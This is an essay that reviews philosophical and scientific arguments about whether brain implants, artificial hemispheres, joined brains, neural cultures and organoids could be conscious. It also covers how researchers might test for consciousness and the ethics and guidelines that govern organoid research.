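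Schneider could reply that r₁ is almost entirely living brain and so deserves more trust than rₙ. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer that this would help only if the loss were sure to come early and in a form that people notice. The amount of living brain left also doesn't matter if the signals reaching it are the same as before, because it then has no way to detect the loss.

Real chips would be imperfect, so patients might well report losses. Surgeons would find these reports useful, since a patient whose food has lost its taste has a good reason to want the old region back. But such a report would show that the chip was a faulty copy that had changed how the brain works. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest a modest use for the test along these lines, to check that chips preserve the brain's organisation at a scale that outward behaviour doesn't reveal.

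### Trouble for the replacement argument

Chalmers's argument that experience would survive gradual replacement assumes that a rational, attentive person, like Joe at the basketball game, couldn't be badly wrong about their own experience, though it doesn't use the patient's reports as evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that gradual replacement is just the kind of situation in which introspection should fail, so a sceptic about silicon should expect Joe to be mistaken.

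Chalmers's argument still has some force. Halfway through the replacement, Joe would be a conscious person who experiences a dull pink and sincerely calls it bright red. That is much stranger than the case where all his neurons are gone, when a sceptic can say that nobody is there to be mistaken. How much stranger depends on how people know their own experiences. If they rely on signals from other parts of the brain, as in the example of thirst, Joe has been misled in an ordinary way. If they are directly acquainted with their experiences, it is hard to understand how he could get the colour so wrong. The audience problem therefore greatly weakens the argument for people who hold the first view, but weakens it less for those who hold the second.

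The roboticist and philosopher Murray Shanahan uses a thought experiment about gradual replacement to argue against integrated information theory. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that a computer simulating a human brain, however faithfully, would break up into many small systems with low phi. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines secretly replacing Tononi's neurons with a simulation on an external computer, which gradually removes the brain's physical feedback loops. This "Twin Tononi" continues to defend the theory and insist that he is conscious.

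Then someone shows the twin a scan of his own head. He has to reject the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the theory. The real Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he is certain of, so his twin will too, and will give up the theory. The real Tononi has to say that his twin is wrong, even though both became certain through matching chains of cause and effect in which phi had no role.

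Shanahan also imagines torturing the twin, then switching Tononi's own neurons back on. If the theory is right, nobody felt anything, so Tononi should accept $10,000 to go through it again, provided the experimenters first wipe the memory. Shanahan thinks nobody would take the money, however firmly they believed the theory. But someone who was 95 per cent sure of the theory could reasonably refuse, because they would still see a one-in-twenty chance of being tortured. The point about certainty is harder to answer, because if phi makes no difference to what people say about their experience, interviewing a patient can't reveal whether a chip has lowered it.

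### What happens when the hemispheres are separated

Watanabe's test is based on patients whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy. Koch explains in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* that the visual cortex in your right hemisphere receives everything to the left of the point you are looking at, and your left hemisphere receives everything to the right. You see a single scene because the hemispheres communicate, mainly through the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that the surgeons cut.

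Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested such patients from the 1960s onwards, work that won Sperry a Nobel Prize in 1981. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes the method. The patient stares at a point between two screens, which hide the patient's hands. A picture appears on one screen for a tenth of a second, too briefly for the patient to look directly at it, which would send it to the other hemisphere as well.

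If a picture of a spoon is on the right, the patient can name it, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. If it is on the left, the patient typically says they saw nothing. Yet their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out a spoon by touch. Sperry concluded that the patients had two separate streams of consciousness.

*Split brain* (2017) challenges this conclusion with extensive tests of two patients. As expected, they couldn't compare a picture on one side with a picture on the other. But they were fully aware that something had appeared, whichever side it was on, and could respond to either side with either hand. The study's subtitle describes this as "divided perception but undivided consciousness". Other explanations are possible, because each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and deeper parts of the brain remain connected. Researchers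 still disagree about how many streams of consciousness these patients have.

Watanabe needs only the weaker claim that each hemisphere can produce visual experience by itself. People who have lost one hemisphere to surgery remain conscious, which is good evidence that one is enough for consciousness.

### An artificial hemisphere

Watanabe wants to replace one hemisphere with a machine that has its own visual field. OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), an announcement of one of his lectures, explains that the person would then check whether the left and right halves of the scene appear unified. If they do, Watanabe concludes that the machine is conscious and that its consciousness has joined the person's.

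How the machine is connected matters a great deal. An ordinary visual prosthesis sends signals from a camera to the visual cortex. If the patient sees something, the cortex has produced the experience and the camera needn't have any, much as Nasuto and Bishop say that an implant's host supplies the understanding. Watanabe thinks the links between hemispheres are different because neither hemisphere produces the other's experience, an arrangement he calls "master-master". Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, argues that if the machine's links imitate these natural ones, the person will see the machine's half of the scene in fine detail only if the machine itself is conscious.

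Building the links would be extremely hard. On his project page at the University of Tokyo, Watanabe proposes cutting the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures, and inserting a thin chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the chip. He doesn't think electrodes in the cortex would be good enough. He cites a 2009 study by Mark Histed and colleagues, who found that a pulse there activates scattered neurons, some far from the electrode, so engineers can't produce a precise pattern of activity. In a cut bundle, they could in principle reach every fibre separately. But there are roughly 200 million fibres, and cut fibres in an adult's brain hardly regrow.

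The machine would be a network of simulated spiking neurons. Researchers would copy its wiring from thin slices of a dead person's brain, then train it on something like a lifetime of video. The work is still theoretical, but in Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, Watanabe says the hardware might be ready in a decade or so and that tuning the network to behave like a mammal's brain will be harder. He also hopes to use the method for mind uploading by moving a person's memories into the machine before the living hemispheres die.

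### Who sees the machine's half?

The test works only if the living hemisphere cannot build the machine's half of the scene by itself, and it might be able to. In the 1970s, Charles Gross and colleagues found that many neurons high in a monkey's visual system respond to objects on both sides, but stop responding to one side when the links between the hemispheres are cut. So each hemisphere seems to receive a lot of information about the other's half of the scene.

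Watanabe's answer is to look for a case where the person sees a difference that the interface doesn't transmit. Suppose the machine sends the living hemisphere identical signals whether its camera shows a circle or an ellipse. If the person still sees the difference, the living hemisphere can't have got it from those signals.

The trouble is that the person couldn't tell anyone. If the living hemisphere controls speech and receives the same signals for both shapes, its answers can't depend on which shape the camera is showing. Information theory expresses this as an inequality:

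I(shape; answer) ≤ I(shape; signals)

I is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing gives about another. If circles and ellipses are equally common, it takes one bit to know which is on the screen. Signals that are identical for both shapes carry zero bits about the shape, so the person's answers do too, and the person will be right half the time by guessing. The machine could press a button with the hand it controls, but then the experimenters would be relying on the machine's own report, which the test is supposed to avoid.

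Watanabe accepts that his proposal appears to violate the laws of physics, and suggests that ordinary brains do the same. To explain this, he proposes that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in neural activity. In a chaotic system, a tiny local change soon affects everything else. When the machine's neurons respond to a circle, the effects would spread through both hemispheres. Nobody could infer the circle from these effects without knowing the starting state of every neuron with infinite precision, so Watanabe says they don't carry information in the normal sense.

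But the ripples can carry information about the shape even if an engineer can't decode it. They do if they reliably make the person say "circle" for circles and "ellipse" for ellipses, rather than guess.

Suppose engineers record everything the machine sends to the living hemisphere when a picture flashes on the machine's side. Later they turn the machine off, return the living hemisphere to the state it was in before, and play the recording. The person again says that they saw the picture. Either they did see it, which means a living hemisphere can produce the experience from signals alone, or their report was false. In both cases, the original report didn't prove that the machine was conscious.

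*Creating Conscious Machines* (Watanabe, 2024) recommends connecting a machine to our own brains and "seeing for ourselves", but it makes little difference if the experimenter is also the patient. Everything the living hemisphere believed or remembered about a shared experience would be the same with the recording, even if the experience would perhaps be obvious to whoever had it. Watanabe's design does improve on the chip test in one respect, because it leaves an entire living hemisphere as a witness. That hemisphere is almost certainly conscious, but it still knows only what the machine sends it.

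Watanabe also suggests an animal experiment that seems more useful. Researchers would cut the links between an animal's two hemispheres and replace them with an artificial connection that could filter out the fluctuations. The animal would then have to match pictures on the left with pictures on the right. If it succeeded with the full connection but failed with the filter on, Watanabe would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. That result would show that the fluctuations carry something the brain uses, but showing that they are consciousness would take a further argument. Because both hemispheres would be living, researchers could learn how they cooperate without having to decide whether a machine feels anything.

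### An influence or a part?

If no report can settle whether an implant belongs to its host's mind, we need a theory to settle it. Integrated information theory has an exact rule for this, called exclusion. The current version of the theory uses system phi to determine which physical systems are conscious, and structure phi to determine how much consciousness they have. Under exclusion, a patch of matter is conscious only if its system phi is higher than that of every other patch that overlaps with it (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026, *Integrated information theory*).

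The rule comes from the idea that an experience is definite, meaning that when you have one, there isn't a second, slightly smaller experience in your brain minus a few neurons. Barrett and colleagues say this is a reasonable assumption, though it isn't obvious from introspection.

Something can therefore affect every part of a conscious system without belonging to it. *An information integration theory of consciousness*, which used an early version of the theory, includes a model of two joined hemispheres with eight elements each and a combined phi of 72 bits. A seventeenth element sends signals to all sixteen, but including it lowers phi to 10 bits. Under the theory's current rule, the sixteen would form a conscious system that excludes the extra element.

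An implant could be in the same position. Suppose two patients have each had their colour area replaced, one with a conventional processor and the other with a brain-like chip whose parts act directly on one another and on the surrounding neurons. Both implants send the same signals to the rest of the brain. The phi values here are invented.

| Implant | System phi of the living brain alone | System phi of the brain and implant together | Integrated information theory | Functionalism |
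|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional processor | 40 | 5 | The implant is outside the mind, and colour is probably lost | The implant is part of the mind, and colour remains |
| Brain-like chip | 40 | 48 | The implant is part of the mind, and colour may remain | The implant is part of the mind, and colour remains |

Both patients look at a tomato and say that it is bright red. Under integrated information theory, the first patient is probably wrong about her own experience, because the processor sends her brain the signals that lead to her report but doesn't contribute to what she sees.

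Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, used a small example to show why a conventional computer scores so low on phi. They simulated a circuit of four logic gates on a simple computer. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the computer has 117 gates and does everything the circuit does, but its system phi as a whole is zero. It breaks up into small fragments, which would be the same whichever circuit it was simulating. The original circuit, by contrast, counts as a single unified system.

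Such a difference can arise even without a computer. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) describes three small systems that do the same thing and go through the same sequence of states but have different phi structures.

This is also a problem for Watanabe's test. If his simulated hemisphere ran on a conventional computer, supporters of the theory would say it had no unified experience, whatever the patient reported seeing.

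Functionalists count both implants as part of the mind because both perform the same function. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) also questions how Findlay and colleagues apply their own theory. It argues that if consciousness depends on a system's own point of view, the analysis shouldn't start by dividing the computer into logic gates, because that division is an outsider's choice. The analysis could instead start from the states and transitions of the system being simulated.

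Supporters of the theory can answer that the right way to divide a system is whichever gives the highest phi, not whichever is convenient. The search for it covers different sizes of component, lengths of time and definitions of a component's state. The disagreement is over whether a simulated neuron could be one of the components, or whether they must be physical parts, such as single transistors or groups of them.

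Nobody can do this calculation for an implant in practice. Barrett and colleagues point out that phi isn't well defined for real physical systems, and that researchers have never computed it for one. They add that the boundaries of conscious systems would shift with the activity inside them. An implant whose phi was close to the threshold might therefore join and leave its host's mind many times a day.

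### Two brains, one fibre at a time

Koch uses the exclusion rule to predict what would happen if engineers connected two people's brains. He doesn't expect much from connecting a brain to a computer, which he compares in GeekWire to having a search engine in your head, but he considers another brain different because it already has a high phi.

Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* (2025) reports a debate in which Koch imagines adding more and more fibres between his own brain and his opponent's, until there are as many as connect the two hemispheres of one brain. At first, each man would see what the other was seeing. Then, past some threshold, their minds would abruptly merge.

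We can see why the merger would be abrupt by using some more invented numbers. Say each brain has a system phi of 50. With a few fibres between them, the pair has a phi of 1, so there are two minds. With millions of fibres, the pair reaches 49, and there are still two minds, though each greatly influences the other. A few more fibres bring the pair to 51. Neither brain now has the highest phi among the systems it overlaps with, so neither is conscious separately, and the pair has a single mind. In organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory*, Koch tells interviewer Hans Busstra that both minds would be gone and a new "über-mind" would replace them.

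Koch mentions conjoined twins whose brains are connected through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, have such a connection. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. The twins have separate personalities and sometimes disagree, which fits Koch's prediction for brains below the threshold but also fits most other theories.

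The sudden merger is harder to believe. Adding one fibre to 100 million would hardly change what either brain did, yet it would end two people's existence as separate minds. Chalmers objected to something similar in the replacement argument, where swapping a single neuron would make all experience vanish. Koch accepts the jump because it follows from the theory. It would be almost impossible to check. The two mouths might go on saying "I" and "you" for a while, but this wouldn't prove that there were still two minds, because phi doesn't control what people say.

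Functionalists would expect two minds to become one gradually as more fibres connected the brains. They might ask how much of the information reaching one brain is available to the other for speech, memory and planning. With few fibres, the two people would be like friends who talk a lot. With enough fibres, a fact that either brain learned could immediately guide what both bodies did, and it would make more sense to speak of one mind. In between, there might be no definite number of minds. Functionalists could likewise think that an implant becomes part of its host's mind by degrees, as it performs more of the mind's functions.

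## Judging whether grown tissue is conscious

Unlike two people whose brains had been joined, neural tissue in a dish can't describe any experience it has, so researchers have to judge from the outside whether it is conscious. Some start with a theory of consciousness and check whether the tissue meets its conditions. Others look for signs that accompany consciousness in humans, or for features that every known conscious creature shares. These methods have produced opposite answers about existing tissue.

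### A yes for DishBrain

Montoya and Montoya (2023), in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, conclude that DishBrain, the culture that played Pong, could be conscious. Despite the paper's title, DishBrain was a flat culture, not an organoid. Three of the four kinds of theory they applied gave no support for consciousness. The culture has no long-term memory or system for evaluating things, so it falls short of a global workspace. It lacks the layers and areas needed for recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to signals that loop back within the brain's sensory regions. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states, which no one expects of a culture.

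That left integrated information theory, in the version Tononi published in 2004. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Any system with a phi above zero is conscious to some degree.
2. DishBrain's neurons are densely connected, respond to the game and improve at it.
3. So DishBrain's phi is above zero.
4. So DishBrain is conscious to some degree.

The problem is the step from 2 to 3. Montoya and Montoya didn't calculate phi, but claim that a value above zero "can be deduced from the firing rate". Phi depends on how much the parts of a system affect one another, and neurons can fire often without doing so. Suppose two cultures in separate dishes received the same signals about the ball, and software added up their spikes to move one paddle. Both would fire as the ball approached, but the two cultures together would have a phi of zero because nothing passes between them.

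The neurons within a single culture do connect, so its phi may well be above zero, whether or not it ever plays Pong.

Montoya and Montoya go further and say that DishBrain's phi is high, partly because the culture learned. But the cerebellum shows that learning is a poor guide to phi. Birch (2024) points out in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, and helps people correct their movements. Yet people born without one can have otherwise normal cognitive development. Tononi's explanation is that the cerebellum's phi is low because it consists of many small circuits that hardly interact.

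The first premise also makes the requirement for consciousness very easy to meet, since even a photodiode (a simple light sensor) can have a phi above zero. The current version of the theory would also require the culture as a whole to pass the exclusion rule.

### Caution when theories disagree

*Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) examines what a wider range of theories imply about the organoids that laboratories already grow. According to integrated information theory, these organoids could be conscious. Panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some kind of experience, also allows this, because many panpsychists think living things have distinctive experiences. Biological naturalists might treat an organoid's human genes and development as reasons to think it is conscious. Enactivists deny that organoids are conscious,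 because an organoid has no body with which to explore its surroundings.

Under other theories, whether the organoid is conscious depends on how far it has developed. A first-order representational theory would require it to represent its surroundings in a form that could guide further thinking. A higher-order theory would also require it to represent those representations.

Niikawa and colleagues don't conclude that organoids are conscious. They argue that people should treat them as if they were:

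1. Theories disagree about whether organoids are conscious, and nobody can settle the disagreement.
2. If organoids are conscious, treating them as unconscious could harm them. If they aren't, treating them as conscious does them no harm.
3. Whenever both of these things are true of something, people should assume that it is conscious.
4. So people should assume that organoids are conscious.

Premise 3 is the hardest to accept, because Niikawa and colleagues count every theory that academics discuss seriously. Panpsychism is one of these, so the premise seems to cover amoebas and electrons. Niikawa and colleagues answer that their principle is for ethical problems people already have, and nobody is troubled by how we treat electrons. But a creature's suffering doesn't depend on whether anyone already worries about it. Their better answer is that they would drop the assumption if it harmed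 others too much, for example by stopping research that sick people need.

Some researchers assume that an organoid is conscious so that they can ask what its experiences might be like. They compare this to smelling vanilla from a closed box. If you know the box contains ice cream, you can tell its flavour from the smell, but otherwise the box might contain biscuits or perfume. A conscious organoid that responds to light may have simple visual experiences, and one that resembles the brain's emotional circuits may have simple emotions.

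These guesses could help researchers decide which organoids to treat most carefully, but they aren't evidence that any organoid feels anything. They also rely on findings from whole brains. Activity in the visual cortex accompanies sight in people with whole brains, but it may not accompany any experience in an isolated piece of visual cortex.

The kind of experience matters because if an organoid experienced only a flash of light that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant, researchers might have nothing to protect it from. Karola Kreitmair argues in *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* that what we can find out about an organoid's consciousness isn't enough to determine how researchers ought to treat it.

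### Brain waves like a baby's

The most striking physical evidence comes from a 2019 experiment in which Cleber Trujillo, Muotri and colleagues grew organoids of cortical tissue for ten months and recorded their electrical activity every week. Long quiet periods alternated with short bursts in which many neurons fired together. Over time, the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular, as happens in babies born early. The team then took a statistical model trained to estimate the age of preterm babies from their brain waves and applied it to the organoids. It estimated the age of the older ones better than chance.

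Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, writes that the software found no significant differences between the organoids and the babies. Birch explains that this claim goes too far because the model used whatever the two had in common and wasn't designed to look for differences. Similarly, a program that had learned to estimate children's ages from their heights would do better than chance at ordering young trees by age.

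Even a close match might be only weak evidence of consciousness, since synchronised bursts also occur in epileptic seizures and dreamless sleep. A brain may need these bursts to develop normally, whether or not it feels anything at the time. Birch still calls the result a wake-up call, because it showed how far organoids can develop if left to grow.

### The case against isolated tissue

Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, object to starting from a single theory, because there are more than twenty and none has general support. They look instead for requirements that most of the theories share. They are discussing isolated organoids, which get no signals from a body or the outside world and can't act on anything. Their first argument is about the past:

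1. Only a brain with a history of having a body, and of sensing and acting, has a genuine chance of being conscious.
2. An isolated organoid has no such history.
3. So an isolated organoid has no genuine chance of being conscious.

This requirement is weaker than Bishop and Nasuto's demand for a living body. A dreaming person may be almost cut off from the world, but their brain has the right history. Croxford and Bayne point out that every brain we know to be conscious developed in a body, and that this shapes its wiring. Children born with cataracts in both eyes always have trouble seeing shapes if surgeons don't remove the cataracts until after the age of ten. Adults who develop cataracts can see normally again as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later. Croxford and Bayne also compare this to reading, which people learn only by spending a long time with words.

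But until recently brains could develop only in bodies, so we would expect every known conscious brain to have developed in one. The children with cataracts can see, though badly. Their case suggests that early experience affects how well people see, but leaves open whether they need it to have any visual experience at all. And unlike reading, feeling pain may not require learning.

Croxford and Bayne's second argument is about representations, which are states that stand for something:

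1. Only systems that have representations can be conscious.
2. A state is a representation only if something uses it as one.
3. Nothing in an isolated organoid uses its states in this way.
4. So isolated organoids aren't conscious.

They illustrate premise 2 with seaweed that washes up by chance in the shape of the word "dragon". The seaweed doesn't mean anything unless somebody treats it as a word. Similarly, an organoid might contain a map of the body like the one in a person's touch cortex, but the map would represent nothing if the organoid never used it to feel or move anything.

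Integrated information theorists reject premise 1. Croxford and Bayne reply that if such a liberal theory is a reason to protect organoids, it is also a reason to protect thermostats. This consequence is awkward, but it doesn't show the theory is false. People who accept premise 1 might still question premise 3, since one group of neurons in an organoid could use signals from another group to regulate its own firing. But it would be hard to say what those signals were about in tissue that had never been in contact with anything else. Croxford and Bayne add that people who think consciousness depends on representation should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars than about isolated organoids.

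### Measuring the echo

Doctors have a similar problem with patients who can't respond after a brain injury. Marcello Massimini and colleagues in Milan developed a measure for them called the perturbational complexity index. It works by stimulating the brain and measuring how complicated the echo is:

1. A magnetic coil held against the scalp gives the cortex a brief jolt.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next few hundred milliseconds. The researchers repeat this many times and average the results, to remove activity that the jolt didn't cause.
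3. Software converts the response into a table of ones and zeros. Each row is a place in the cortex and each column is a moment. A one means that this place was clearly responding at that moment.
4. A compression method, similar to the one that makes zip files smaller, counts how many different patterns it needs to rebuild the table.

The index is then

PCI = (c × log₂ L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns and L is the number of entries in the table. H corrects for the balance of ones and zeros. It equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the proportion of ones, so it is 1 when they are evenly balanced and lower when they aren't. A large, completely random table scores about 1.

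Suppose an electrode array recorded from 1,024 places at 1,024 moments, and half of the entries were ones. Then L is 1,048,576, log₂ L is 20 and H is 1. The index is 0.2 if the method needs 10,486 patterns and 0.5 if it needs 26,214.

The score is low if the response stays near the site of the jolt, or if the whole cortex does the same thing at once. It is high if many areas respond, each in its own way. Such a response suggests that the areas are both connected and specialised, as they should be in a conscious brain according to integrated information theory.

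In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been having experiences. Some were awake, and others were asleep or under anaesthetic. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. People on ketamine, who didn't respond to anything but later described vivid dreams, scored above it. The team then tested patients with severe brain injuries. The index was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 who showed small but definite signs of awareness, and in nine of 43 who showed none. Those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it.

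Lavazza and Massimini proposed using the index on organoids in 2018. Most tests for unresponsive patients involve playing sounds or giving instructions, and an organoid can't hear or understand them. Measuring the index requires only stimulating the tissue and recording from it, and an electrode array can do both.

Ilaria Colombi, Massimini and colleagues adapted the index for flat cultures of cortical neurons in 2021. Left alone, these cultures fire in slow, synchronised waves, rather like a sleeping brain. When the team added a drug that imitates one of the chemicals that keep the brain awake, the cultures' spontaneous activity became much more complex. But the index rose only moderately, unlike in intact brains and slices of cortex. The researchers suggest that a complex response to stimulation may require more organised circuits than a flat culture has.

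The cut-off is harder to transfer to organoids than the method. Casarotto and colleagues could choose 0.31 because they compared people's scores with what those people told them. Croxford and Bayne point out that organoids give no such reports, and that humans may be too different from them to provide the standard. The score also depends on how many places researchers record from and how large a response has to be to count as a one. Setting the cut-off too high could lead researchers to ignore suffering, and setting it too low could stop useful research to protect tissue that feels nothing.

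A complex response to stimulation is also not enough to show that tissue is conscious. If you change one character of a message, a good encryption program produces a completely different output, and the same change always produces the same output. The pattern of changed digits would be almost impossible to compress, but nobody would take this as a sign that the program was conscious. This isn't a problem with human patients, because doctors already know they are testing a human brain. With organoids, the index would be more useful for comparing similar tissue over time than for judging whether it is conscious. If a new way of growing organoids doubled the score, researchers would have a good reason to examine them more closely.

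### What a computer changes

Croxford and Bayne exclude tissue connected to a computer or robot from their conclusion, and say there may be a strong case for caution about such tissue. A digital controller can provide what isolated tissue lacks, including signals from a real or virtual world and a way to act on that world.

How well this answers their arguments depends on details such as when the signals begin. In the first argument, bodies matter largely because they shape the brain as it grows. Zhou and colleagues kept their food-finding cultures for about two months before testing them, so the neurons had formed most of their connections before they received any signals about food. If a controller began sending such signals in the first week, the tissue's history would be closer to that of a brain that grew in a body.

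As for the second argument, the software in the food-finding task, not the tissue, treats certain spikes as "left". Tissue would be a better candidate for having its own representations if one region used another region's signals to choose between actions.

A controller also makes behaviour possible. Birch notes that the most widely accepted signs of feeling in animals are behavioural, and that similar tests may become possible once organoids have inputs and outputs. But the software might be producing the signs. Suppose a robot backs away whenever its culture receives a certain pulse, as if the pulse hurt. If the software reverses the robot whenever the neurons fire rapidly, any pulse that excites them will make the robot back away.

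Researchers could check by changing the software so that a high rate means "forward". If the robot then keeps driving towards whatever triggers the pulse, its earlier retreat depended on the software's labels. If it learns to back away again, the tissue is helping to avoid the pulse. That result would be more interesting, but a system can learn to avoid something without feeling it.

The controller could also distort the perturbational complexity index, because in a closed loop the computer's responses to the tissue would become part of the echo. To measure the tissue alone, researchers would have to pause those responses for the half-second or so of each recording. A functionalist might want to leave the computer responding, because the mind in question could belong to the tissue and the computer together.

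### The brainstem rule

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that we need a way to make decisions about possible minds while scientists still disagree. By sentience he means the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, such as pain, and he advises against the broader definition that DishBrain's makers used. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he recommends asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither.

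A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to identify the risks to its welfare and design precautions. Birch counts a possibility as realistic if it follows from a theory with real evidence behind it. These theories range from those that limit sentience to primates to those that extend it to insects. He leaves out panpsychism and the full version of integrated information theory, which he considers too speculative to guide policy. This exclusion is the main reason he and Niikawa and colleagues reach different conclusions about the same tissue.

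Birch excludes today's organoids as sentience candidates because they have no working brainstem, the part of the brain that controls waking and sleeping. Doctors accept that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing. Cortical tissue alone wouldn't have basic feelings under either of two views. Some theorists think the upper brainstem produces these feelings by itself, while others think the cortex produces them but needs the brainstem as a computer needs its power cable. Birch doesn't exclude organoids for being small, since he counts bees as candidates and they have only about a million neurons.

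Birch therefore proposes a "brainstem rule". A neural organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates its arousal and gives it sleep-wake cycles. He adds that "A functional equivalent of a brainstem (even if artificial) would also suffice." An organoid without a brainstem could still become a candidate for some other reason. Once an organoid qualifies, people should start to discuss precautions, even though it may not be sentient.

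The clause about artificial brainstems matters most for hybrids, because a digital controller could be one, but it is also the least clear part of the rule. A computer could give a culture a lot of background stimulation for sixteen hours and very little for the next eight, and the culture's activity would rise and fall like that of an animal that wakes and sleeps. A simple timer could do this, and that hardly seems enough to make the tissue a candidate. A controller would be much closer to a brainstem if it monitored the tissue and adjusted how readily the tissue responded, based on the tissue's condition and what was happening around it.

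Croxford and Bayne's objection to an earlier paper by Birch and Heather Browning helps explain the difference. That paper relied on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who thinks the upper brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex. On Croxford and Bayne's reading, Merker thinks it can do this only because it combines information about the body's needs with information about the surroundings. Sleep–wake cycles in an animal are a good sign that the whole brainstem is working, but cycles produced by a computer may show only that it is following a schedule. The rule would be better for hybrids if it required the controller to do more of what a brainstem does.

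### Do current tissues need protection?

Many experts see no need to protect organoids today. *Ethical, legal and social aspects of human cerebral organoids and their governance* (Pichl, Ranisch and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews in which organoid researchers didn't share ethicists' concerns. Germany's national academy of sciences saw no possibility of conscious organoids for the foreseeable future, so it considered existing law sufficient. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this sort of dismissal premature.

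Birch, who argues for precaution, agrees with the sceptics about present tissue but wants people to decide in advance what would change their minds. If a type of organoid became a sentience candidate, he would consider banning it or requiring an ethical review that weighed the possible harm against the benefits. An organoid wouldn't need a body to suffer, because people who have lost a limb can still feel pain in it.

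He also warns against too much caution. Restrictions on organoids could lead scientists to use more mice, and would then protect tissue that might feel something at the expense of animals that certainly do.

Knowing when organoids become conscious would help scientists avoid making them suffer. But Pichl and colleagues point out that scientists might cause suffering by growing conscious organoids on purpose to learn what makes them conscious, and that without such experiments they may cause it by accident. Lavazza thinks scientists probably shouldn't grow organoids for this purpose, because it would mean using a possible subject of experience merely as a tool.

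### What the guidelines require

The main international guidelines, from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, sort projects by ethical sensitivity. The 2021 edition put organoid research in category 1A, which is exempt from specialised oversight, though ordinary rules still apply, such as those on consent from cell donors. Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum (2025), in *Organoid Ethical Typology*, explain that category 2 research should go through a dedicated review process, and that projects might have to move to a stricter category as the tissue becomes more complex. The society's 2025 revision of the guidelines dealt with embryo models, not neural tissue.

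Category 1A has no exception for tissue connected to a computer, so adding a digital controller doesn't trigger a special review. Putting the same tissue in a mouse would bring it under the rules on animal experiments. Pichl and colleagues think the rules are adequate for now but may stop being so as organoids become more complex or researchers combine them with computers. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) describes the Baltimore Declaration, in which scientists who promote organoid computing call for continuing ethical discussion and for safeguards against consciousness emerging in organoids.

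The law offers even less protection. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024) write in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* that organoids are legally property. In Germany, protecting them for their own sake might require changing the constitution, because it guarantees scientific freedom and allows limits on it only to protect other constitutional values. These values include animal protection but not organoid protection. Birch suggests that Britain could license research on sentience candidates much as it licenses animal experiments.

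Kataoka and colleagues expect tissue connected to computers to be among the first to raise the question of legal personhood. One reason is that if such a system wrote music, somebody would have to decide who owned the rights to it, whether or not the system had feelings.

### The criteria applied to one culture

The food-finding cultures are a good test case because they are recent and work in a closed loop. Some of the criteria were written for organoids, so applying them to a flat culture goes slightly beyond their intended use.

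| Criterion | What is known about the culture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phi above zero (Montoya and Montoya) | Its neurons connect and respond to signals, but nobody has calculated phi | Conscious, if their reasoning is right |
| Assume consciousness when theories disagree (Niikawa and colleagues) | Theories disagree about it | Treat it as conscious for now |
| A history of sensing and acting (Croxford and Bayne) | It had a simple virtual body, but only after two months of growth | Doubtful |
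| Using its own states as representations (Croxford and Bayne) | Pulses stand for the food's direction, but software interprets the response | Doubtful |
| Perturbational complexity index | Nobody has established a cut-off for cultures | No result |
| Brainstem rule (Birch) | It has no brainstem, and its controller doesn't regulate arousal | Not a candidate under this rule |

The two positive results require the least from the culture, which would get them even if it had never found any food. Many simpler pieces of living tissue would get them too. The last result is the easiest for an engineer to change, because a new program that regulated the culture's arousal might make it a sentience candidate without any change to its cells. The present guidelines would not require anyone to review the new program.
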